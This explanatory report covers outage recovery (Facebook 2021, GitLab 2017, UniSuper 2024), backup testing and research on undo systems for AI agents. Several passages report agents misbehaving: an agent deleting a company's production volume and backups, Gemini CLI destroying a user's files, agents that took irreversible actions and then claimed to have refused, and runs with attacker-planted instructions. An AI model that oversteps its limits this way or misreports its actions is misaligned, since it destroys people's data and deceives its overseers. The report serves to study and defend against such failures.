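On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide for about six hours. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta later that month, explained the causes the next day in *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage*.

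Facebook's data centres communicate over a private network called the *backbone*. During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure the backbone's available capacity disconnected all of its links instead. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug let it through.

A safety feature then made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which direct people to its websites, stop advertising their location to the rest of the internet if they can't reach the data centres. That makes sense when one facility has a bad connection, because users can go to another. This time every facility lost its connection, so all the servers did this at once, and nobody could find them even though they were still running.

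The failure also disabled the tools needed to repair it. Engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network or the separate emergency one, and many of their diagnostic tools didn't work without DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, which were designed to be hard to enter, and the routers inside were hard to modify even in person. The NZ Herald reported that some office staff's digital badges no longer opened doors.

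The audit tool was a form of pre-action approval. A program doesn't get tired as Anthropic's testers did, but one with a bug is likely to miss the same bad command every time, even when a tired person may still catch it on the next try. Facebook relied on the tool to stop a command that could disconnect everything. *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the security researcher Fred Cohen as saying that "no single act should have this level of consequence". He is right about the design, but his claim that Facebook was negligent is harder to judge because the company never published details of the command or the bug. The article cites an estimate that the outage cost Facebook about $60 million.

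The same command got past approval and cut off the network that engineers needed for the recovery. To avoid that, a company needs a way in that doesn't depend on the system it has to repair. Facebook had an emergency network for this purpose, but it also failed.

The locked buildings show that a defence against attackers can slow recovery from a mistake. Facebook considers better security every day worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is a reasonable judgement, but engineers could still practise entering a data centre with the network down, time it, and speed up the procedure without removing any locks.

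### What the storm drills covered

After Facebook restored the backbone, bringing everything back at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts. Facebook had practised this kind of recovery in its "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline and then brings it back. Engineers used that experience to increase the load gradually, and services returned without another systemwide failure. Meta (2023) later reported that its monitoring systems received an unprecedented surge of requests after the backbone came back.

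None of Facebook's storm drills had simulated losing the backbone. When a drill shuts down one region, engineers can still use the company's network and their usual tools to bring it back. Facebook had therefore practised restarting data centres, but not reaching them without the network. How much the drills helped with the restart is uncertain, because the only evidence is the company's own opinion.

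Meta has since put more work into tools for recovering systems that depend on each other. Meta (2022) introduced BellJar, which engineers use to test how a low-level system recovers when its supporting services are missing. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency in which engineers needed it. A faulty update caused Meta's scheduler, the software that starts and stops programs on its servers, to stop programs that should have kept running. One of these was a service the scheduler needed, so the scheduler stopped too. Engineers normally reversed updates through the scheduler, so they could not reverse this one.

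As in 2021, the failure had disabled the usual means of repair. This time the engineers used the BellJar tools to start a temporary copy of the scheduler with the faulty code switched off. The fault had also reached only one data centre, because Meta introduces updates in stages, so moving traffic elsewhere kept the outage short for most users. The staged update probably helped users more than the recovery tools did. Meta made drills with the tools mandatory, because real emergencies are too rare to keep engineers in practice.

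Storms have become more severe. By 2023, Meta had been isolating single regions for about ten years but had never tested a sudden loss of power (Meta, 2023). *Lights Out, Systems On* (Meta, 2026) reports that the company now cuts power to large production regions without preparing them first.

Meta worked up to this in steps, starting with regions not yet in use and copies of production regions, then moving to its smallest live regions. A region is 50 to 60 times the size of the unit whose failure Meta normally plans for. One problem was that the signal to shut down services also shut down the software that sent it, so the remaining services never received it. Meta fixed this by letting the controlling software ignore power-related shutdown signals.

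Before the tests, Meta decided that it could accept brief errors and a limited number of broken server racks, but not lost data, permanent damage to a building or lasting effects outside the region. Similar limits would suit a drill with a destructive agent. But the limit on effects outside the region rules out switching off the global backbone in a live test, since that would affect every region. Meta would have to practise for a repeat of the 2021 outage on a copy or in a simulation, and *Lights Out, Systems On* doesn't describe such a drill.

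### Choosing faults by analysing hazards

Random faults would probably not have caused either Diskerase or Facebook's outage. Shutting down servers at random doesn't create an empty filter, and a database that treats an empty filter as "everything" may be working as its programmers intended. Nino therefore argues in *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026) that "the injection of random failures is insufficient to anticipate losses". She still considers fault injection valuable, but wants engineers to choose the faults by analysing how the system could cause a loss.

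She adds a method called *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, which grew out of work by Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT. Analysts start by listing the losses they want to avoid and the *hazards*, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad enough circumstances. They then draw a diagram of which parts control which others and what information comes back, and ask how each action in the diagram could be unsafe. Google's article on its use of STPA lists four ways an action can be unsafe, and the table applies them to stored data.

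| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when it should | The nightly backup stops running |
| It is the wrong action | An agent deletes the live volume instead of the staging one |
| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | An agent deletes the old database before anyone has checked the new one |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | A clean-up job deletes the test files and continues into the live ones |

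Finally, analysts look for the causes of each unsafe action. The program sending the command may be faulty or have bad information, the command may never arrive, or the part receiving it may not carry it out correctly.

Google uses a 2021 outage to illustrate the importance of information. An automated program reduced the computing resources reserved for any service that wasn't using its full share. It received a figure for one critical service that was far too low and planned a large cut. The system waited several weeks before making the cut so that somebody could object, but it never notified anyone. The cut caused a significant outage.

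Delayed deletion can fail in the same way, so a drill should check that someone reads the warning email.

Treating a hazard as a lasting state also gives engineers time to act. PocketOS's agent deleted the volume in nine seconds, but the danger had existed for as long as an account-wide token was stored in a file and the only recent backups were on that volume. Anyone who had looked for that combination could have removed it before the deletion.

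Nino calls her combination of STPA and chaos engineering Fragere, and demonstrates it on a bank's AI agent. One hazard is that the agent makes a payment the customer didn't authorise. To test for this, a customer says they will buy a $2,000 laptop if they save $500 this month, and the agent fails if it buys the laptop. Another hazard is that the connection to the bank's systems slows down and the agent goes ahead with a transaction that has already timed out. To test for this, the experiment delays each call to the bank by five seconds under heavy use. Both experiments run outside production, so a failure costs nobody any money.

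The second experiment needs a better definition of failure. Nino defines it as the customer seeing a timeout when the bank has not processed the transaction. It seems more dangerous for the customer to see a timeout when the bank has processed it, because the customer may try again and pay twice.

Nino shows how to design such experiments but doesn't report how many defects they found. Google offers more evidence for STPA. Its analyses found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to harm, and each took only weeks of an engineer's time. One instructor of the *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) has used STPA and a related method on dozens of critical Google systems over five years. But the number of scenarios found doesn't show how many outages the analyses prevented, and Google has not published a comparison with engineers who spent the same weeks looking for problems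 another way.

STPA also depends on an accurate diagram. The engineers who reviewed Google's database test did not know how many services would stop working if they blocked one database in a hundred. They found out by running the test, so they could easily have left those dependencies out of a diagram.

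## Deleted data and its backups: GitLab and UniSuper

In the outages at Google and Facebook, companies mostly lost machines or connections, and their data survived. After a deletion, recovery depends on whether a usable copy exists somewhere the deletion didn't reach. Two organizations had to look for such a copy after deletions that involved no attacker. GitLab, which hosts software projects, lost its main database in January 2017 when an engineer deleted it, and UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, lost data in May 2024 because of a mistake by Google's staff.

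### GitLab's missing backups

GitLab.com kept its database on a primary server, which handled every request, and a secondary server, which copied each change and could take over if needed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that heavy load that evening made the secondary fall behind. The primary had already discarded the change records that the secondary needed to catch up, so engineers had to empty the secondary's data directory and copy the whole database again.

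GitLab's engineers emptied the data directory on the secondary database server, but the program for copying data from the primary hung without explanation. At about 23:30 UTC, an engineer guessed that leftover files were to blame and tried to empty the directory again, but mistakenly ran the command on the primary. The engineer stopped it after a second or two. GitLab (2017) reported the next day that only 4.5 GB of about 300 GB remained.

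GitLab had four ways of copying its data:

| Method | State on the night |
|---|---|
| Secondary server | Engineers had just emptied it |
| Daily dump (a file with the database's contents) | The storage folder was empty |
| Daily disk snapshots on Microsoft's Azure cloud | GitLab had never switched them on for the database |
| Daily snapshot for the staging environment | It worked, but the latest was almost 24 hours old |

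The dumps had failed because of a version mismatch. GitLab's software package chose which version of the dump program to run by checking the version of the database on the same machine. The dumps ran on a machine with no database, so the package defaulted to an older dump program, which stopped with an error every time. The system sent an email about each error, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails because they lacked a required signature. Nobody had tested restoring a backup because nobody was responsible for it.

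Luckily, an engineer had taken a snapshot by hand at 17:20 to test new software in staging. GitLab restored it, so the recovery point was about six hours. The recovery time was about 18 hours, nearly all of it spent copying data off staging's cheap, slow disks. GitLab estimated that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts. Customers' code survived because it was on other servers, and GitLab used it to recreate the lost projects in a basic form, without their discussions.

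Requiring a colleague's approval would probably not have prevented the deletion. Emptying the secondary's directory was a reasonable thing to try, and the reviewer could easily have missed that the command was about to run on the wrong server. GitLab made its servers easier to tell apart on screen but put most of its effort into recovery, because it reasoned that a safer delete command would protect only against that one mistake and not against the many other ways of losing data.

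### UniSuper's deleted private cloud

UniSuper manages more than A$135 billion for about 647,000 members. It had moved from two Melbourne data centres to *private clouds*, groups of virtual machines that Google runs for a single customer, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

In early 2023, Google's staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for UniSuper and left a field blank. The tool filled in a default that nobody knew about, a one-year term, and the system automatically deleted the private cloud when the term ended. Google normally warns customers only before deletions they have requested, so UniSuper got no warning (Google Cloud, *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers*, 2024). An approval step would have worked here, because anybody at UniSuper would have refused the deletion.

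In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) said it had duplicated its systems in "two geographies" and that the deletion removed both. Google Cloud later clarified that this was one private cloud spread across two zones of the same region. Using two zones protects against a fire or power cut in one of them. But both zones were part of one subscription, so deleting it would have deleted everything in both, however far apart they were.

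UniSuper credited the recovery to copies it kept with another provider. Google Cloud reports that backups in its own storage service, in the same region, also survived and were instrumental in the recovery, along with third-party backup software. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* claims that UniSuper would have lost everything without the outside copy, which conflicts with Google's report. Both companies had reputations to protect, and neither has published how much data came from each backup. The backups at Google survived because they were in a different service from the one that deleted the private cloud. An outside copy is safer because it would also survive the loss of the whole Google account.

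The outage reportedly began on the evening of May 1 (FST's *UniSuper systems back online after ‘unprecedented’ outage*). Members could log in again at midday on May 9, most services returned by May 13, and the last ones returned on May 15, according to UniSuper's *outage update* (2024). Basic access therefore took about seven and a half days to restore, and full service took two weeks. Engineers had the data, but they also had to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications, and the network and security settings that connected them.

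The recovery point seems to have been close to zero. UniSuper's *what we have learned from our systems outage* (2025) reports that no member data was lost, and attributes this to backups of both the machines and the transaction records. Early in the outage, UniSuper expected to show members their balances as of April 29, so some restored copies may have been a couple of days old, with later transactions added from the records.

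UniSuper also had to account for investment switches that members could not make during the outage. It backdated their written requests to treat them as if the outage had not happened. This is compensation, since nobody can restore a missed trading day. UniSuper also warned members not to send a request twice, because it might pay them twice.

GitLab lost more data than UniSuper but restored service much sooner. UniSuper did far worse by the availability formula, but a pension fund should still prefer UniSuper's outcome. Members can tolerate a week without a website if their pensions still arrive, as they did at UniSuper, but six hours of missing transactions could leave thousands of balances wrong.

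### Which copies survive which deletions

*Replication* keeps a second copy of a database up to date by repeating every change on it. A *snapshot* records the contents of a disk or database at one moment and is usually stored in the same account. A *backup* is a separate copy that engineers can load back into the application. In a *restore test*, engineers try loading a copy back, which is the only way to know that it works.

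GitLab's engineer deleted files on one server, so replication would have protected the data if the secondary had been intact. Replication doesn't protect against a deletion made through the database itself, such as an agent's command to empty a table, because the secondary repeats the command almost at once. Google's *Data Integrity* therefore warns engineers not to treat replication as a means of recovery.

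GitLab later added a replica kept eight hours behind the live database. In October 2018, a user deleted a label that linked many issues and proposed code changes. Engineers paused the replica, moved it forward to just before the deletion, and exported the missing records. GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) reports that this took 90 minutes, whereas just fetching the full backup of about 2 TB would have taken around five hours.

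| Copy | One server's disk wiped | Records deleted through the database | Whole account deleted | Damage noticed a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | Survives | Lost | Lost, if in that account | Lost |
| Replica running eight hours late | Survives | Survives if someone notices in time | Lost, if in that account | Lost |
| Snapshots in the same account | Usually survive | Survive, minus recent changes | Lost | Survive if kept long enough |
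| Backups in another account | Survive | Survive, minus recent changes | Survive | Survive if kept long enough |

PocketOS's agent caused a smaller loss of the kind in the third column, because the same request deleted the volume and its backups. In June 2024, a few weeks after UniSuper's outage, Australia's financial regulator, APRA, wrote to the companies it supervises about this risk. *Security and adequacy of backups* (2024) calls for access controls that prevent any single person or account from deleting both the live data and the backups.

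Damage that nobody notices is harder to survive. In February 2012, Google Music began using a redesigned program to erase tracks that users had deleted. The program also removed about 600,000 tracks that they had not deleted, and Google only found out in March, after a user complained that songs were being skipped. The program had removed about 161,000 of these tracks before Google backed them up. Google could replace most of those from its music store, but needed users' computers to upload the rest again.

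Among 19 data recoveries that Google studied, the hardest involved damage that engineers discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went live. Google found that people report most such problems within 60 days, and lists 15 to 60 days as common delays before a deletion becomes final. Railway's delay is only 48 hours. GitLab now takes a full database backup every hour and records every change in between, but keeps these backups for only 14 days. They would let GitLab restore very recent data after a sudden deletion, but might be no use after a month of slow damage like Google Music's.

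### What a restore drill should include

A drill should use a full-size copy of the data. GitLab's slow disks would have barely slowed a one-gigabyte test, but they added most of a day to the real recovery. When Google Music restored 1.5 petabytes from tape, the job was so large that engineers had to split it into 5,475 commands. Typing one a minute would have taken more than three days, so they wrote a program to issue them.

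The people on call should run the drill from the written instructions, because it is much better to make a mistake there than in an incident. GitLab's engineers used their delayed replicas in a real incident in March 2026. The database was by then split into three parts, and all three replicas had to stop at the same moment. Somebody ran a command that turned one replica into an independent database. It could no longer follow the original, so the team had to rebuild it. The database software displays a hint about that command at that step, and GitLab's *Deleted Project Restoration* now tells engineers to ignore the hint.

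The drill should run in a separate account, with a key that can read the backups but cannot change the live system, so that nobody needs the production credentials. Then a slip like GitLab's in 2017 damages only the test copy, and the team learns whether it could recover if the production account were gone. A restored copy can also send real messages by accident, so GitLab removes *webhooks*, which are automatic messages to other systems, from its staging database.

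Someone must check that the restored data are correct, because a service can start normally even when they are not. GitLab runs queries on its restored database every day and checks restored code disks for recent changes (GitLab). These checks would catch an empty or outdated backup but could miss damage to older records. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), an experiment in which researchers corrupt an agent's own files and then restore them, measures five results separately: whether a backup was available, whether the restored files matched it exactly, whether an independent health check passed, how much was lost, and how long it took. Separate measures are useful because a restoration can match the backup exactly and still fail if the backup was bad.

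The last requirement is to measure recovery time. The measurement should run from when the data disappear until customers can use the service, because PocketOS lost most of its two days before anyone started the restoration. GitLab holds a drill every quarter and records the recovery point and recovery time against its targets. It has run most of these drills in staging, and GitLab's *FY26* sets a goal of moving them into production.

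Restoring a single customer's data is also worth practising. If an agent deletes one customer's records in the morning and nobody notices until the afternoon, restoring the whole database to its morning state would erase the work everyone else has done since. Engineers instead have to extract the missing records from an old copy and merge them into the live database. GitLab tells its staff to plan for four to six days of effort to recover one deleted project, with no guarantee of a full recovery.

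Google's experience offers some evidence that practice helps. When Gmail lost a significant amount of users' data in February 2011, the team had already simulated restoring Gmail from tape many times. It could estimate how long the job would take, and it recovered more than 99% of the data before the estimated finish. The Google Music team had held a drill only weeks before its emergency and used a tool it had tried in that drill. The work still took five days instead of the estimated two, partly because a contractor left 1,862 of the 5,337 tapes behind and an unrelated failure occupied the team for two days. As with Netflix's exercises, the evidence comes from the company itself and includes no unpractised teams for comparison.

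### When full restores are impractical

Cost, the usual objection to frequent full restorations, is a weak one for a company the size of PocketOS, which would need only a rented server for a few hours and someone's attention. The work is worth automating at GitLab's size. GitLab's restore program rents a large server, loads the backup, and normally removes the server afterwards so that GitLab stops paying for it.

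For the largest systems, the objection is correct. Google gives the example of 700 petabytes of data, which a single program reading 300 megabytes a second would need more than 70 years to read once. Splitting the work among 10,000 programs would reduce that to under three days, but only if engineers had organised the data in advance so that the programs didn't interfere with each other.

Google therefore checks old data once, after it has stopped changing, and then backs up only new data. This makes backups quick but can make restorations fragile. After three years of daily additions, a full restoration has to apply more than 1,000 backups in order, and any of them may be faulty. Google also runs programs that look for contradictions in live data, such as a folder that lists a missing file. Gmail runs most of these checks every day and spreads the largest over 10 to 14 days. The checks can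 detect damage early, but they don't test whether anyone can repair it.

Another partial method is to restore a random sample. Every hour, GitLab restores one randomly chosen disk of customers' code. If a share f of the disks have bad backups, the chance of finding at least one in n tests is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A week of hourly tests gives n = 168. If 2% of backups are bad, the chance of finding one that week is about 97%. If only one in a thousand is bad, it is about 15%. Sampling is likely to find a widespread fault, like the version mismatch of 2017, but likely to miss a rare one. It also can't show what would happen if every disk needed restoring at once and all the restores competed for the same network.

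GitLab doesn't test restoration for some other files, such as users' uploads, because its storage service keeps old versions and delays deletion. Those are good protections, but in 2017 GitLab left its Azure snapshots off because it assumed its other backups were sufficient. An occasional test would take little effort and would check whether the current protections are sufficient.

### How often restorations fail

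Good data on backup failures are scarce. In *Getting Back Up*, Amvrosiadis and Bhadkamkar (2016) analysed 775 million jobs from more than 20,000 installations of backup software over three years and found that most errors came from incorrect settings. GitLab's dump failure fits that pattern. But the analysis covers the jobs that backup software runs, and a backup job can finish without errors yet leave a copy that nobody can restore.

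IDC (2025) reports a February 2024 survey in which backup-related errors were involved in about a third of the cases where organisations lost data. The survey was done for Zerto, which sells recovery software, and the figure is a poor guide to how often backups fail overall because it leaves out every restoration that worked. APRA based its warning on its own supervision of financial companies. Insurance News' *APRA warns of data back-up weaknesses* reported that the regulator had seen too little testing of whether these companies could recover their systems and data, but APRA gave no count. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026), a review of how manufacturers recover from ransomware, lists excessive trust in backups among nine common ways that recoveries fail. It does not estimate how common each one is, because large companies and famous incidents dominate the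 public record.

An organisation that wants a value for r, the share of the loss that restoration recovers, will have to measure its own. If a team has completed ten restorations in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, since a process that fails 26% of the time has a 5% chance of ten straight successes (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ten quarterly drills take two and a half years. A year of successful daily restorations lowers the upper limit to 0.8%, provided that the system doesn't change much in that time. Automating the restorations makes it possible to test the backups that often, but the people still need their quarterly practice.

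## Undoing what an agent has done

Restoring a backup returns a whole database to an earlier moment, even when only one mistake needs reversing. Extracting one deleted project from a backup takes GitLab's staff days. Undo systems for agents record what each action changes as it happens, so that a person or a program can reverse only that action.

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this approach. Checking a command before it runs is hard because the reviewer has to work out what the code will do. They argued that judging the result afterwards is often much easier, provided the user can undo the action or has limited the damage it could do. For example, a user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address but refuse to let it deal with a bank.

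### Checkpoints, transactions and inverse actions

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a system's state that software can restore. Some tools save only files, while others also save the memory of running programs so that the programs can continue from the same point. A checkpoint works no matter which command did the damage, which suits agents that can run any command, but it covers only what somebody chose to include.

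A *database transaction* groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A rollback command can cancel the changes until the program *commits* the transaction, which makes them permanent. Rollback therefore helps only if someone notices the mistake before the commit. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a tool that lets agents write to a database and found that it committed each change before returning a result, so a later rollback had nothing to cancel. Saving the old values beforehand and writing them back did undo the changes.

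An *inverse action* reverses a step, as deleting a file reverses creating it. Software can keep inverse actions on a *stack*, a list from which it always takes the newest entry first. If an agent renames a folder and then edits a file inside it, for example, the software should undo the edit first, while the file is still at its recorded path.

Some actions can't be undone exactly. The *saga pattern*, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced for databases in 1987, splits a long job into steps and gives each one a compensating step. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, then can't find a rental car. The software cancels the hotel and then the flight, but the customer may have to pay two cancellation fees.

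*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) proves that no planning method can avoid such costs once the agent has acted. The result follows almost directly from the paper's definitions, but it is still useful. A cleverer agent can't make a past booking cheaper to cancel, so engineers can reduce the cost only by changing the tools or the order of the work, for example by leaving the irreversible step until last.

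### How AgentRewind works

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (*AgentRewind*, 2026) built a system that restores both an agent's files and its *context*, the record of instructions, commands and results that the model reads before each decision.

1. A recording program saves the agent's working folder after each model reply and each command. It uses Git, a version-control program, with a separate store outside the folder.
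2. The program links each saved folder to the context at that moment. Together they form a checkpoint.
3. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it asks for a list of earlier checkpoints, chooses one and writes a note about what went wrong.
4. The program stops the run. It removes files created since the checkpoint, reverses edits and brings back deleted files.
5. It reloads the earlier context from its log without running any command again, and adds the note. The agent then continues from there.

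In one test task, an agent had to repair Astropy, a software library for astronomy, and then catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. The agent took a destructive action by running the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones.

When the agent carried on, it made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. When it started from scratch, it got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library, and all 26 attempts failed. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before the cataloguing, kept the repairs and finished the task with the right setting.

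The main experiment used 82 engineering tasks. After each submission, an automatic checker reported the first failed requirement to the agent. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Carry on, with a second model approving each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
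| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind's improvement over carrying on is too large to be due to chance with either model, but its lead over starting again could be due to chance with the smaller one.

The 34.1% result for pre-action approval is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because the reviewer was a small model and the system blocked an action whenever the reviewer's answer was unreadable. The experiment also measured finished work, so the result didn't count any damage the reviewer prevented. Anthropic's classifier rarely blocks harmless actions, so it would probably have interfered much less.

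Zhuang and colleagues also designed the tasks, and many include operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, which favours a system that can rewind. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks, AgentRewind completed 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for carrying on without rewinding, a difference of only four tasks.

Undoing only part of an agent's work can be worse than undoing none of it. When AgentRewind was set to restore the agent's context but not its files, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of tasks, far fewer than with no rewinding at all. This was probably because the agent was working from a record that no longer matched the disk.

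AgentRewind restores only the working folder. It can't reverse a network request or a change to an outside service, so it would not have brought back PocketOS's volume. It also leaves out files that hold secrets, such as the ".env" files where developers often keep passwords, so a rewind presumably would not restore one that an agent deleted.

### An undo stack for cloud repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses inverse actions for agents that repair failing cloud services. It accepts an action only if it has a matching undo. It can make some deletions recoverable by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

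A repair plan can contain up to 20 commands. Before running one, STRATUS records the state of the system and measures how bad the problem is:

severity = w₁·A + w₂·V + w₃·L

A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. If the plan crashes the system or leaves the severity higher than before, an undo program works back through the stack; otherwise the changes stay. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a repair temporarily raises the severity from 15 to 22 but ends at 11, so STRATUS keeps it. Another repair ends at 30, so STRATUS reverses it, returning the severity to 15.

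With GPT-4o, an older model, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems when it could undo failed attempts and retry, 3 when it could retry without undoing them, and 2 when it had only one attempt. The test was small, but its result agrees with AgentRewind's. Agents seldom succeed by retrying in an environment they have already damaged.

The severity score, like availability, does not count lost data. A deletion might trigger no alert, break no guarantee and leave every machine healthy, in which case STRATUS would keep it. STRATUS has rules against destructive commands, but Chen and colleagues concede that these may not catch everything. It also assumes that only one of its agents changes the system at a time.

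### Recovery outside the agent

An agent that has just caused damage may be a poor choice to repair it. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed, and its move commands destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to undo the moves, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly argues that recovery may need people or systems that don't rely on the agent's picture of events.

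The agent's own report is also an unreliable guide to what needs undoing. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should not act, found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

STRATUS avoids part of this problem because its undo program follows the stack mechanically. AgentRewind relies on the agent to notice that it is stuck, which agents often fail to do. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model read the full records of 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but the agent acted on it in only seven.

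Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, added a separate reviewer that examines the agent's progress at intervals, even if the agent hasn't asked for help. If the reviewer calls for a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint without the problem, to save as much good work as possible. It also keeps lessons from the abandoned attempt but marks them as history, because a file the agent created before the rollback, for example, may no longer exist. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points.

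Returning to an earlier point doesn't help if the agent then makes the same mistake. Wang and colleagues, relying on a model's judgements, estimated that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, they attributed the fault to the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. Nobody reran the tasks to check these judgements, but AgentRewind's success rate did fall from 87.8% to 51.2% when the agent went back without its note.

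### Five classes of reversibility

All of these systems need information about which actions they can reverse. In a study published in November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi proposed labelling every tool in advance. They drafted labels for 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | It changes nothing outside the agent | Run | 333 |
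| R1: restorable | The exact earlier state can come back | Run, then notify the user | 31 |
| R2: compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance | 18 |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4: irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never run without explicit permission | 115 |

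An action belongs in R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is acting can already restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The deletion of PocketOS's data did not meet the last two conditions, because only Railway could restore the data, and by the time it did, car-rental companies were already working without their bookings.

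Of the 203 tools that can change something, the registry classes 115 (57%) as irreversible. Irreversible actions are much rarer in ordinary use, where Anthropic put them at 0.8% of tool calls. The registry counts each tool once, however rarely agents use it, and normally classes it by its worst effect. The labels are also drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance.

### When a colleague has edited the same file

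Restoring an earlier state can be a mistake even when the saved copy is perfect. Suppose a shared file lists a company's prices. At 10:00 the software saves a copy, and then an agent mistakenly changes a price from $40 to $400. At 10:20 a colleague adds a paragraph about holiday opening hours. At 11:00 somebody notices the wrong price and clicks "undo". Restoring the 10:00 copy would correct the price but also delete the colleague's paragraph.

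A *whole-file restore* puts back the 10:00 copy, which corrects the price but deletes the colleague's paragraph. A check that compares the file with the original would still show a perfect match.

A more careful program restores the file only if it is unchanged since the agent's edit. Here it detects the colleague's new paragraph, so it stops and prompts a person to decide what to do. The colleague's work is safe, but the wrong price stays in the file until somebody responds.

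A *three-way merge* compares three versions: the file just after the agent's edit, the saved original and the current file. Compared with the agent's version, the original has $40 instead of $400, and the current file has the added paragraph about holiday hours. These differences are in separate places, so the program can restore the price and keep the paragraph. If the colleague had also edited the price line, the program would have to stop and let a person choose the price.

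Waghmare and Sufi ran this comparison on four variants of a test file. All four gave the same results.

| Colleague's later edit | Whole-file restore | Only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| In a separate paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and keeps the current file | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
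| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and keeps the current file | Stops and keeps the current file |

The three-way merge is the best default for text, but it only compares words, so the result can contradict itself. If the colleague had written "the holiday surcharge is 10% of the $400 price", the merge would restore $40 in one paragraph and leave $400 in the other. The tests made the edits one after another, so they don't show what happens if somebody saves the file during the restoration.

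The same problem affects databases. In another test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, but the other person's row was gone. An undo test should therefore check that the undo removed the mistake and kept later work.

### What undo cannot reach

*Always-On Agents* distinguishes between reverting an agent's stored memory, compensating for a half-finished job, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. Methods for reversing outside effects matter most but are the rarest in the research it surveyed.

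Disclosing data is the clearest example of an action that can't be undone. Readers can remember a public post after it is deleted, so Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message. Replacing a leaked password prevents anyone from using the old one again, but doesn't recover data that someone has already copied.

Once a message has been delivered, an agent can only send a correction. The "undo send" button in some email programs works by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it. A company could similarly hold an agent's emails for an hour, much as Railway delays deletions, though this would slow its replies.

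Companies can sometimes cancel a payment before it settles. After that, getting the money back usually depends on the recipient's cooperation, and Zhai and colleagues class settled transactions as irreversible. Mistaken trades can be worse because the price may have moved before anyone tries to reverse them. Vanlightly gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose systems made incorrect trades in 2012.

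Restoring data doesn't undo an agent's physical effects. If an agent sends the wrong dimensions to a cutting machine, someone still has to repair or replace the metal after the design file is restored. For actions that can't be undone, Patil and colleagues recommend limiting the damage in advance, for example by letting an agent read emails but not send them.

The last limit is that backups expire. Suppose an agent corrupts some customers' addresses and nobody notices until the last good backup has expired. The damage could be undone at first but became irreversible, although the agent did nothing more. Waghmare and Sufi's system requires anyone who relies on saved copies to state how long the copies last, but their tests didn't cover what happens after the copies expire.

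### Approval only for irreversible actions

Waghmare and Sufi's policy lets an agent run R0 and R1 actions freely, but the agent must ask a person about most others. This is appealing because people have little attention to spare, as Anthropic's approval experiment showed, and a mistake that someone can reverse in a minute doesn't need much of it.

To estimate the effects of their program, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly on customer-service and office tasks, and counted the actions for which it would have asked for approval. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. Waghmare and Sufi could link a successful attack to a specific action in 29 of these. Their program would have asked for approval of that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule requiring approval for every action that writes something would have covered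 it in 18.

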